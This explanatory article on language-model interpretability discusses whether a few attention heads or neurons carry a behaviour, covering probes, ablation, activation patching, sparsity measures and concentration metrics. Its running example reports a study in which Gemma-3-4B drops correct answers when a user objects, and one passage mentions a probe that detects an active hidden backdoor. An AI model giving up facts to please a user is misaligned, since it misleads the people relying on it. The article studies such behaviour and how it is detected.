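# When a few attention heads or neurons carry most of a signal in a language model

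## What it means to say that a few components carry a signal

A large language model computes each next word with many thousands of small parts. Interpretability researchers try to work out which of them matter for a given behaviour. They score each part by how much it contributes to the behaviour, and often find that a handful score high and a great many score close to zero. They have reported this pattern for sycophancy (a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of the facts), hallucination and many narrower skills.

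Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" On 31% of the questions, the model answered correctly and kept its answer. On another 21%, it answered correctly but dropped its answer after the challenge. For example, it correctly said that Tyrannosaurus lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus, then switched to Stegosaurus when challenged. They then trained a separate classifier on each of the model's attention heads to tell sycophantic replies from the rest. The classifiers were accurate for only a small subset of heads, mostly in the middle layers.

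The statement that a few heads carry the signal for sycophancy can mean at least four things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, according to the configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). The vector begins as the token's embedding, a starting value that the model looks up for that token, and every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Since each layer only ever adds, the end result is a sum:

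final residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all feed-forward blocks

The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the rescaling as a change in the weight of each term. It makes sense to ask for a part's "share" only because the formula is a sum. The terms are not independent, though, because each part computes its output from what earlier parts have put into the stream.

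An attention head moves information from one token to another. It computes a short vector for each token so far, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and converts the average back to full length before adding it to the residual stream. The weights, called the attention pattern, depend on how well the current token matches each earlier one. In Llama-3.1-8B the short vectors have 128 entries, so a single head can add vectors in many directions.

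A feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one token at a time. It expands the stream into a longer list (14,336 numbers per layer in Llama-3.1-8B), passes the list through a nonlinear function, and maps the result back. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron with one fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector the block adds to the stream.

Attention heads and neurons differ when a single one has several functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the fragments of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. A head can in principle write these outputs in separate directions, so that later components can distinguish them. A neuron with three meanings writes along the same line for all three, so only the activity of other neurons can determine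 which meaning applies.

Language models have far more neurons than attention heads. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) counts 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 458,752 neurons. Larger models have more of both. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral-Large, with about 123 billion parameters, has 88 layers, each with 96 heads and 28,672 neurons, which comes to 8,448 heads and about 2.5 million neurons. "A few" is therefore relative, since one per cent of Llama-3.1-8B is about ten heads or 4,600 neurons.

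### Reading a signal and interfering with it

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It is usually linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total into a probability. For a head with activation vector h, this is p = σ(w·h + b), where w contains the weights, b is the constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

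A probe's accuracy depends on how common each outcome is. With the proportions in the sycophancy example, a rule that always guessed "keeps the answer" would be right in 31 of 52 cases, about 60%, without looking inside the model. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so a perfect ordering gets 1, while guessing gets 0.5, as does the rule that always gives the same answer. Barez and colleagues cite a linear probe that detected when a model's hidden backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

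Probes only read a model's activations, so to learn whether a part matters for the output, researchers have to intervene on it and measure the result. A model gives every candidate for the next token a raw score, called a logit. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to other measures because it is nearly linear in the residual stream, so the contributions of separate parts roughly add up. Probabilities do not add up this way, since a part that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still mislead, because if the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, an intervention that merely damages the model will raise the difference.

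Researchers usually interfere with a part by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with something else. Zero ablation puts in zero, which is crude because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Mean ablation puts in the part's average activation over a dataset. Activation patching, the most controlled version, puts in the part's activation from another input. A researcher might run the model on "The Louvre is in", save one head's output, and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer then shifts from Rome towards Paris, the head must have passed on something about the landmark, because the two prompts are otherwise identical. The choice of method does not always change the outcome. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

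### Four claims in one sentence

With these tools, "a few components carry the signal" splits into four claims.

1. **Activity.** On any given input, few neurons (or heads) are active, and the rest output zero or close to it.
2. **Prediction.** A few components are enough to predict the behaviour: a probe that sees only them does about as well as one that sees everything.
3. **Influence.** Only a few components change the output when a researcher alters them.
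4. **Exclusivity.** These components are the only place where the model produces the behaviour.

Each claim requires different evidence. Counting activations is enough to establish activity. Testing prediction requires labelled examples and a probe, and testing influence requires ablation. Establishing exclusivity requires searching for alternatives to the chosen components, even if those components score highly.

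The head probes on Gemma-3-4B measure how well this form of sycophancy can be predicted from the heads' outputs. Probes on other parts of the model also predicted it, with 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the feed-forward outputs. This suggests that the signal is not exclusive to a few heads, although Genadi and colleagues describe it as "localized to a sparse subset" of them. These figures do not prove that the signal has a second source, because the residual stream contains whatever the heads have added, and the feed-forward blocks read from it.

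### An invented model with four heads

A made-up model with four heads, A, B, C and D, shows that one of the claims can be true while another is false. The model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model then keeps its answer half the time and switches the other half. Versions of the model differ only in their wiring.

Suppose the heads divide the work by topic, so that A handles history, B science, C law and D sport, with a quarter of the questions each. Each head writes +1 or −1 on its own topic and nothing on the others, and the model switches when the total is positive. Only one head in four is active on any question, so the activity claim holds. But a probe on A is right on history questions and at chance on the rest, for an accuracy of 62.5%, and ablating any one head removes the signal on only a quarter of the questions. Predictive power and influence are therefore spread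 across all four heads.

A head can also predict what the model does without affecting it. Suppose heads B, C and D each write +1 or −1 on every question, independently of one another, and the model switches when at least two of them are positive. Head A, in the last layer, copies the majority value and writes it in a direction that nothing afterwards reads. All four heads are always active. A probe on A predicts the switch every time, while a probe on B is right 75% of the time. Yet ablating A changes nothing, whereas zeroing any one of the other heads leaves a tie on half of the questions.

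In an example of influence without prediction, A writes +1 or −1, and a later feed-forward block compares that sign with an unrelated sign in the token embedding. The model switches when the two match. B, C and D are also active, but no later component uses their output. Ablating A breaks the comparison, while ablating any other head has no effect. Yet A's sign alone doesn't predict whether the model switches, because the second sign is equally likely to match it or not, and even a probe on all four heads scores 50%.

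Exclusivity can fail even when the other conditions hold. Suppose A is the only active head and writes +2 or −2, while a feed-forward block independently computes the same verdict from the embedding and writes +1 or −1. The total is then +3 or −3. Only one head in four is active, and a probe on it is always right. Patching in A's value from a question with the opposite outcome changes a total of +3 to −1 and reverses the decision, so A also has influence. But setting A to zero leaves a total of +1 or −1 with the correct sign, so the model still makes the same decisions.

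An experimenter who used only zero ablation here and recorded only the decisions would have called A irrelevant, even though the logit difference dropped from 3 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda make a related point with logic gates. If the output needs only one of two heads (an OR gate), corrupting either head alone does nothing, so testing one head at a time misses both. A list of influential components can therefore be short because the test didn't detect the spare ones. If the output needs both heads (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not bring it back.

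### The same gaps in trained networks

Trained networks can also have activations that predict a quantity without affecting the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, which handles image patches much as a language model handles tokens, to count objects in simple pictures. In the final layers, a linear probe could predict the total count from patches containing objects with more than 90% accuracy, yet moving those activations from one picture to another no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on object patches, but moving their activations did change the answer. The study tested image positions rather than heads, in a network with only 12 layers, so it doesn't establish how often prediction and influence differ in this way.

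*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar gap among learned features, which are recurring patterns that a second network extracts from a model's activations. Ablating features that mattered to both a probe and the model's own output flipped that output substantially more often than ablating an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests exclusivity by looking for different sub-networks that do the same task in GPT-2, a small early language model. It reports two that can each continue sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. Each does this with 100% accuracy while every other connection is set to zero. Of the 2,351 connections in the two together, the sub-networks share 96, or 4.1%. If only one had been found, it would have looked like the only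 part of GPT-2 that can solve the task.

### Two senses of "tail"

The word "tail" is confusing because papers use it for opposite ends of the same data. If each of 1,024 heads has a score, a plot of the scores from highest to lowest starts high and then drops into a long flat stretch. This stretch is called the long tail, and it contains the many heads with small scores. In a histogram with the score on the horizontal axis, the same data form a hump near zero, with the few strongest heads far to the right. Statisticians call that far end the tail, and they call it heavy when extreme values are more common than in a bell curve.

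In a long-tail profile, as in the sycophancy example, a few components have large scores and very many have small ones. "Tail" here refers to the many small scores at the end of the ranking. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the word in its statistical sense, so its "positive and negative tails" are the two extremes of the distribution. The paper scores the heads of six models by how far their push towards the correct answer comes from the relevant passage in the prompt rather than from elsewhere. In every model, a small number of heads have large positive scores, the vast majority have scores near zero, and the bottom 50 all have negative scores.

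Rankings are also easy to misread when scores can be negative, because the most negative heads come last, not the ones nearest zero. In those six models, ablating up to 50 of the lowest-ranked heads affected neither retrieval from the prompt nor recall of learned facts. Elsewhere, researchers have found heads that consistently work against the right answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that disrupting them improves performance. Such heads come last in a ranking by signed score but can be near the top in a ranking by absolute size.

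## Sparse activation on a single input

Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on a given input. Testing for it requires only a rule for when a neuron counts as inactive. The rule is obvious for some older models, but researchers have to choose one for current models.

### From exact zeros to small outputs

Several earlier transformers used the nonlinear function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with a negative input therefore adds nothing to the residual stream, and inactive neurons can be found by looking for zeros. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted them in T5-Base, an early language model from Google. Before training, about half of the neurons were active, because random weights produce positive and negative values equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, with 1.1% in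 the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so about 83 fire on a typical token.

Most current models have moved away from ReLU, as *Spark Transformer* notes, and use gated blocks instead. In the Llama models, neuron i computes two numbers from the incoming vector x and multiplies them:

n_i(x) = SiLU(g_i·x) × (u_i·x) × w_i

Here g_i and u_i are learned input vectors, and w_i is the neuron's output vector. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones without making them exactly zero. For example, it turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03. Almost no neuron's activation is exactly zero, so nearly all neurons would count as active if only exact zeros counted as inactive.

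Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, proposed a threshold on the length of the output vector n_i instead. The SiLU value alone would be a poor guide, because a neuron with a large SiLU value still outputs nothing if u_i·x is zero. In LLaMA-2 7B, they found a long-tail profile in which a few neurons had large outputs on each token and most had small ones.

In ReLU models, the same threshold also counts some neurons with nonzero values as inactive. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, applied it to a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters and allowed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to rise by 1%. The share of active neurons was 61% lower than when counting every neuron with a nonzero value as active.

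### What the small outputs add up to

A single small output may be negligible, but thousands of them together may not be. The output of a feed-forward block, FFN(x), is the sum of its neurons' outputs. If D is the set of neurons whose outputs are shorter than some threshold, then dropping D changes the block's output by exactly the sum of the outputs in D. Zhang and colleagues divide the length of that sum by the length of the whole output and call the result the cumulative error of tail truncation, or CETT:

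CETT = ‖Σ n_i(x) over i in D‖ / ‖FFN(x)‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The formula adds the vectors before taking the length, so the result depends on their directions as well as their lengths.

Suppose a block has 100 neurons, 30 with outputs of length 3 and 70 with outputs of length 0.5. The lengths total 90 for the large outputs and 35 for the small ones, so the small ones account for 28% of the total magnitude. If all 100 outputs are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), their squared lengths add up. The small outputs contribute 70 × 0.25 = 17.5 and the large ones 30 × 9 = 270. The small ones therefore account for 6% of the squared norm, and CETT is √(17.5/287.5), or 0.25.

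Now suppose every output keeps its length, but the 70 small ones all point the same way, while the large ones stay orthogonal to them and to each other. The small outputs now dominate the sum, because they add up to a vector of length 35 and the large ones to a vector of length √270, or 16.4. The whole output has length √(35² + 270), or 38.7, and CETT is 0.91.

The neuron outputs in a real block cannot all be orthogonal. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer writing into a space with 4,096 dimensions, which can hold at most 4,096 vectors that are orthogonal to one another. Some outputs must therefore overlap, and they either reinforce or cancel one another. If the 70 small outputs in the example formed 35 pairs that cancelled exactly, CETT would be 0.

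Because of cancellation, CETT can also fall as the threshold rises. Dropping an output of length 0.4 causes an error of 0.4. Dropping a second output, of length 0.5 and pointing the opposite way, then reduces the error to 0.1. Luo and colleagues state that CETT always rises with the threshold, and they rely on this to find the threshold by binary search. With thousands of neurons, such reversals probably make little difference, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the highest threshold that keeps CETT within the limit.

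In LLaMA-2 7B, Zhang and colleagues found that dropping the smallest 70% of outputs gave an average CETT of 0.2 and lowered performance on a set of standard tasks by about 1%. If the dropped part was orthogonal to the rest, it accounted for only 4% of the squared norm. Dropping 95% lowered performance by more than 5%.

### Sparsity in newer models

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested models newer than LLaMA-2 (2023) with a slightly different rule. For each token, they kept the largest activations until these made up a chosen fraction of the total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. They then measured each model's critical sparsity, the highest share of zeros at which it kept at least 99% of its average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

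| Model | Critical sparsity, pretrained | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% |

These models are much less sparse than T5. Even at 84% sparsity, Gemma3-27B uses about 3,400 of the 21,504 neurons in each layer on every token. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their sparsity figures as a lower bound, since rules tailored to each layer might remove more neurons.

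Larger models tolerate more zeros in this comparison, though the trend is uneven for Qwen. Luo and colleagues trained their own models, with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and similar width-to-depth ratios, and estimated the sparsity each would reach with unlimited data. They found that size had almost no effect. The two results may be compatible, because released models of different sizes also differ in shape and training, and the Gemma models are up to 20 times larger than theirs.

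Mixture-of-experts models replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only some of them on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs 8 of its 128 experts per token. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the individual experts were also sparse, to about the same degree as ordinary feed-forward blocks.

A model's critical sparsity also depends on the task. For LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked text over several passes, it is about 51% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

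The damage from removing activations can grow steeply past a certain point. In *ActTail*, Hou, Song and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest entries from the inputs to the weight matrices in both attention and feed-forward blocks. In LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity rose from 5.11 to 5.86 with 60% of the entries removed, to 8.09 with 70% and to 28.43 with 80%. These percentages aren't comparable with those for neurons, because many of the entries are coordinates of the residual stream.

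### Other scores with the name CETT

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of neurons that predict hallucination, uses Zhang and colleagues' term CETT for a different quantity. Its score is the length of one neuron's output divided by the length of the whole block's output, so each neuron gets its own number. The original CETT gives one number for a whole set of dropped neurons.

The new score doesn't measure the combined effect of small outputs. In the orthogonal version of the example above, each large neuron scores 0.18 and each small one 0.03. In the aligned version, they score 0.08 and 0.01. Before rounding, the large neurons score six times as high in both versions, even though the small ones produce most of the output in the aligned version. The scores also needn't add up to 1, although Gao and colleagues describe the score as a fraction of the information flow. In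 the orthogonal version, they add up to 7.4.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) uses the name CETT for a third quantity, a neuron's activation times the length of its output vector, without dividing by anything. It also expands the acronym differently, as "Contribution Estimation Through Tokenlevel Traits". CETT values therefore can't be compared across these papers.

### One input and a whole dataset

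If 5% of neurons are active on each input, the other 95% might never be active, or every neuron might be active on some inputs. For example, if a layer has 1,000 neurons and each of 10,000 tokens activates 50 of them, there are 500,000 activations in total. Each neuron is therefore active on an average of 500 tokens, or 5%. This average is the same whether the same 50 neurons are active on every token or each of the 1,000 is active on 5% of the tokens.

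Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron fired in the first layer of a trained T5-Base over 409,600 tokens. Activation was sparse on each token, but every neuron fired at least once. A few neurons fired about half of the time, and 93.5% fired on fewer than 10% of tokens. The least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four, and 99% of neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens.

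The active neurons can also change while their number stays about the same. Szatkowski and colleagues found that around 80% of activations remained dispensable at every step as LLaDA-8B filled in code, but the set of active neurons soon overlapped much less with the set at the first step. A behaviour that appears across many prompts could likewise depend on few neurons on each prompt but many overall.

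### Dead neurons

Some neurons seem to be inactive on every input. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, Meta's family of ReLU models, on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons never fired. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

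A neuron that looks dead may just respond to a rare pattern. If it fires independently on each token with a probability of one in 20 million, it has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 20 million tokens. Many of the neurons that do fire in the same layers are very selective. Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 neurons in the largest model that fire only for a particular small group of tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "school" and "Schools". They suggest that early layers can reserve neurons for such patterns because the patterns are few enough to list, while later layers have to represent far more meanings than they have neurons.

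Counting dead neurons also lowers the percentage of neurons that fire on a token. If 70% of a layer is dead and 5% of the layer fires, about 17% of the living neurons are firing. Counting dead neurons also raises the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, even though activation is distributed the same way among the living neurons.

### Concept signals in a few tokens

Activity can also be concentrated in a few tokens instead of a few neurons. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as "animal" or "joy". A token's score for a concept is the dot product of its activation vector with the concept vector, so every coordinate of the activation vector can contribute to the score.

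Most tokens that belong to a concept had unremarkable scores. In pictures of surfaces and materials, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from pictures without the concept, even in the best layers. Yet most pictures with the concept contained at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues call these extreme tokens SuperActivators.

They then used only the extreme tokens to decide whether a concept was present. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases found. Its maximum is 1. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the method scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. On a set of texts labelled with emotions, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative. Including tokens beyond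 the top 5–10% of scores made detection worse.

Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention heads that look for a concept and write the same concept back. In a simplified model of such a head, token i's score s_i becomes

s_i + λ × (weighted average of all scores s_j), with weights proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j)

where λ and γ set the strength of the writing and the looking. Take ten tokens, eight with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one step, the scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the lower two has grown from 1 to 1.27, while the gap at the top has grown from 1 to 1.39. High scores thus pull away from the rest, until attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the differences among high scores become relatively small.

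Ablating heads of this kind in real models shrank the gap between extreme and ordinary tokens more than ablating random heads did. This is good evidence that the heads help create the pattern. The detection results are evidence of prediction, not influence.

### Why training makes activations sparse

Ordinary training doesn't reward inactivity, so sparsity needs an explanation. It might come from the data, since real images and text have structure that a few neurons might capture. Li and colleagues tested this by training vision transformers on images with random labels, on images of random pixels, and on an endless stream of new random pixels and labels. In the first two cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. In the third, the figure reached 10–20% in some middle layers. These figures are all far below the 50% at the start of training, so neither the structure of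 the data nor the ability to memorise it can be the whole cause.

They proposed that gradient descent itself shrinks activations. Suppose a network's last block has activations a_j and output vectors v_j, and training minimises the squared error ½‖Σ a_j v_j − y‖² for a target y. The slope of the error with respect to an active neuron's activation a_i is

a_i‖v_i‖² + Σ a_j (v_i·v_j) over j ≠ i − v_i·y

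At the start of training, the output vectors are random and centred on zero, so the second and third terms average to zero. The first term is positive, so a training step tends to reduce a_i. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The proof covers only the last block, and only the first step, because afterwards the output vectors are no longer independent of the targets.

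Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, offer an explanation for deep networks over a full training run. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and the noise in ordinary training tends to push networks out of sharp minima. Inactive ReLU neurons fit this picture, since a neuron with a clearly negative input stays at zero when its weights change slightly. For ReLU blocks, they derive the relation

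share of active neurons = flatness term / (squared length of the block's inputs × squared gradient at the activations)

where a lower flatness term means a flatter minimum. In their measurements, the ratio fell during training because the denominator grew faster than the flatness term, so flatness can't be the only driver. An equality also doesn't say which side causes the other. Their interventions are stronger evidence: changes to the architecture that were meant to lower the ratio improved sparsity after training by at least 36% in relative terms.

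Two findings fit these accounts less well. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) reports that sparsity emerged in jumps, at about the same time as brief spikes in the loss. It also reports that one standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, produced neither spikes nor sparsity. Li and colleagues, however, saw sparsity with several optimisers.

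Luo and colleagues found that ReLU models became sparser with more training data, while SiLU models became less sparse. Both the gradient proof and the flatness relation were worked out for ReLU, so they explain little of the sparsity in most current models.

### Why activity does not settle importance

A neuron can matter for a behaviour even on inputs where it is inactive. Suppose a ReLU neuron usually has an activation of 2 after a user objects, but stays at 0 whenever the model is about to drop a correct answer, so that an activation of 0 predicts the switch. Zeroing the neuron on those inputs changes nothing, but patching in the 2 from another input might make the model keep its answer.

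Large activations can be just as misleading. Gao and colleagues point out that a highly active neuron may contribute little if its output weights are small. A large output has no direct effect on the choice between two answers if it is orthogonal to the direction that separates them, but a much smaller output along that direction has one. An output that is equally large on every input can't help a probe tell one behaviour from another.

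Some very large activations seem to be tied more to particular tokens than to any behaviour. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes activation spikes that concentrate on specific tokens in early layers, in both gated and ungated feed-forward blocks. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that such large activations explain some of the extreme sparsity they measured in Gemma3-27B, since one huge activation can make all the others look negligible.

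Dropped neurons can still matter when the loss on benchmarks is small. A 1% fall in average accuracy could include the complete loss of a behaviour that the benchmarks rarely test. According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), sparse probes pick representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons, so the neurons a probe leaves out may carry the same signal as those it selects.

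## Measuring concentration with ranked scores and cumulative curves

Researchers describe how concentrated a signal is by scoring every component, sorting the scores and usually drawing a curve. At least four kinds of curve are called "cumulative", and the same percentage means something different on each.

Suppose ten attention heads have contribution scores of 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2. The scores add up to 100, so each one is also a percentage of the total.

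### Four cumulative curves

The distribution function starts from a score x and gives the fraction of the N components that score below it:

F(x) = (number of components scoring below x) / N

Seven of the ten heads score below 10, so F(10) is 70%.

The cumulative share curve starts from a number of components instead. With the scores sorted from the highest, s_1, to the lowest, s_N, it gives the share of the total held by the first k:

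C(k) = (s_1 + … + s_k) / (s_1 + … + s_N)

In the example, the cumulative curve runs through 40%, 60%, 70%, 78%, 84%, 89%, 93%, 96%, 98% and 100%. The top three heads hold 70% of the total score, which is unrelated to the fact that 70% of the heads score below 10. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) selected the heads that together held 90% of the attention paid to certain letters in the prompt, which came to 15 heads in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model. The paper warns that the 90% refers to attention and not to the proportion of heads.

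The Lorenz curve, used in economics, sorts scores from lowest to highest and plots the share held by the lowest-scoring part of the population. Here the top five heads hold 84%, so the lowest five hold 16%. Rotating the cumulative share curve by 180 degrees gives the Lorenz curve. If all scores were equal, both curves would be straight diagonals. The more concentrated the scores, the further the Lorenz curve falls below the diagonal.

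The other two curves require experiments. A top-k curve plots measured performance, such as accuracy or logit difference, against k. In one version, the researcher keeps the k highest-ranked components and ablates the rest, and the resulting performance is often called faithfulness. In the other, the researcher ablates the top k and keeps the rest, and the result is often called completeness. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, rank tokens instead of components and use the terms sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

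Effects in real models don't add up neatly, so the cumulative share curve doesn't reliably predict the two top-k curves. If effects did add up, the top five heads would produce 84% of the effect alone, and removing them would leave 16%. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a small model with the GPT-2 architecture and scored its neurons and individual attention-head channels by how much each pushed up the logit of the predicted token. For a single prediction, 53 components accounted for 90% of the total push. Removing 13 was enough to change the answer, and keeping eight was enough to produce it with every other component at that token position set to zero. Keeping eight random components didn't produce the answer on any of 115 predictions.

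Part of the gap between 53 and eight probably arises because the right token only has to outscore the next-highest token, which may take far less than 90% of the usual contribution to its score. The eight components are also not enough to run the model by themselves, because the test left all the other token positions intact.

A removal curve is more informative when compared with a second curve for an unrelated ability. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, ablating the top-ranked heads sharply reduced retrieval from the prompt but left recall of learned facts intact, so general damage to the model can't explain the drop in retrieval.

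Top-k curves also depend on the ranking. There are 252 ways to choose five heads out of ten, and the curve tests only one of them. If the ranking puts important heads too low, more heads are needed to restore performance, and the signal looks more spread out than it is. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes an example from GPT-2, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Some heads stop later heads from picking the subject's name. They work together and are critical for the task, but a common scoring method gives each of them a low score, so it drops some of them when it keeps only a small circuit. The paper instead uses those scores to select a larger circuit, then prunes it further.

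### Scores that add up and scores that do not

Shares work for contributions to a logit, which roughly add up, but not for probe accuracies.

Suppose ten heads each have a probe that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracies add up to 750%, and the gains over chance add up to 250 points, although no probe can gain more than 50. If the heads carry copies of one signal, a joint probe on all ten also scores 75%. If the probes' errors are independent, a majority vote scores 95%. The ten separate accuracies are identical in both cases, so we need a joint test to distinguish the two cases.

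A head can improve a joint probe even when a probe on that head alone performs at chance. For example, if head A writes the verdict plus random noise and head B writes only the same noise, B alone doesn't predict the verdict, but subtracting B's output from A's gives the verdict exactly.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) found a lot of overlap within single heads. It compared classifiers given a head's whole output with classifiers given just one entry of it, which the paper calls a neuron. In three of its five models, the best single entry matched or came close to the whole head, with AUROCs of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.969. But two ranking methods picked different entries as the best, and the paper concludes that several entries carry overlapping versions of the same signal. Adding up their scores would count that signal several times, so researchers need a top-k curve, which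 plots the accuracy of a joint probe trained on the top k components against k.

Shares also need a meaningful zero. A head turns raw attention scores into weights with the softmax function. Adding the same constant to every raw score leaves the weights unchanged but changes the scores' shares of the raw total, so those shares are meaningless. The raw scores between learned features in Llama-3.1-8B were almost all negative when aggregated by layer, but the weights after softmax are never negative and add up to 1. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which reports these scores, could therefore count a feature as specialised if its ten largest weights in at least one head held more than 95% of the total.

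Vectors need one more step, because their lengths don't add up to the length of their sum. Cunningham and Cirone solve this by measuring how far each vector points along the total. If the vectors v_i add up to o, the contribution weight of v_i is

c_i = (v_i · o) / ‖o‖²

These weights always add up to 1, and a vector that points against the total gets a negative weight. Cunningham and Cirone use them for tokens in attention, but the formula works for any sum of vectors, including the earlier block with 30 large and 70 small neuron outputs. In that block, the small outputs together get 6% of the contribution weight when all the outputs are orthogonal, and 82% when the small ones all point the same way.

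Cunningham and Cirone also tested their weights with both kinds of top-k curve, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by the absolute value of the weights, then removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens. Removing the top tokens did more damage than it did when tokens were ranked by attention, and removing the bottom tokens did less.

### Three numbers for one ranking

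The simplest summary of a cumulative share curve is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share:

n_80 = the smallest k for which C(k) is at least 80%

In the example, the top four heads reach 78% of the total and the top five reach 84%, so n_80 is five. Similarly, n_90 is seven. n_80 does not show how the total is divided among the heads on either side of the cutoff. It would also be five if five heads scored 16 each and the other five scored 4 each.

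The effective number of components takes every score into account. If p_i is component i's share of the total, then

n_eff = 1 / (p_1² + … + p_N²)

Ten heads with equal shares give 10, and one head carrying the whole signal gives 1. The ten heads in the example give 1 / 0.2258, or 4.4, so the signal is as concentrated as if 4.4 heads shared it equally. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses the same formula, called the "participation ratio", to measure how many dimensions a set of text embeddings fills. It compares the result with an entropy-based version, which is more sensitive to small values and gives 6.2 for the ten heads.

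He, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "effective number" differently in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, to mean the smallest number of heads whose combined contributions exceed 90%, which would be seven in the example. They trained a replacement for the attention layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The replacement splits attention into thousands of narrow units. About half of these units came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two and the rest from three or more.

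The Gini index measures how far the Lorenz curve sags. It is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. Goswami, Murthy and Das (2016), in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*, derive the usual formula by cutting the area under the curve into a triangle and a row of trapeziums. With the shares sorted from the lowest, p_(1), to the highest, p_(N), the result is

G = 1 − 2 × Σ p_(i) × (N − i + ½) / N

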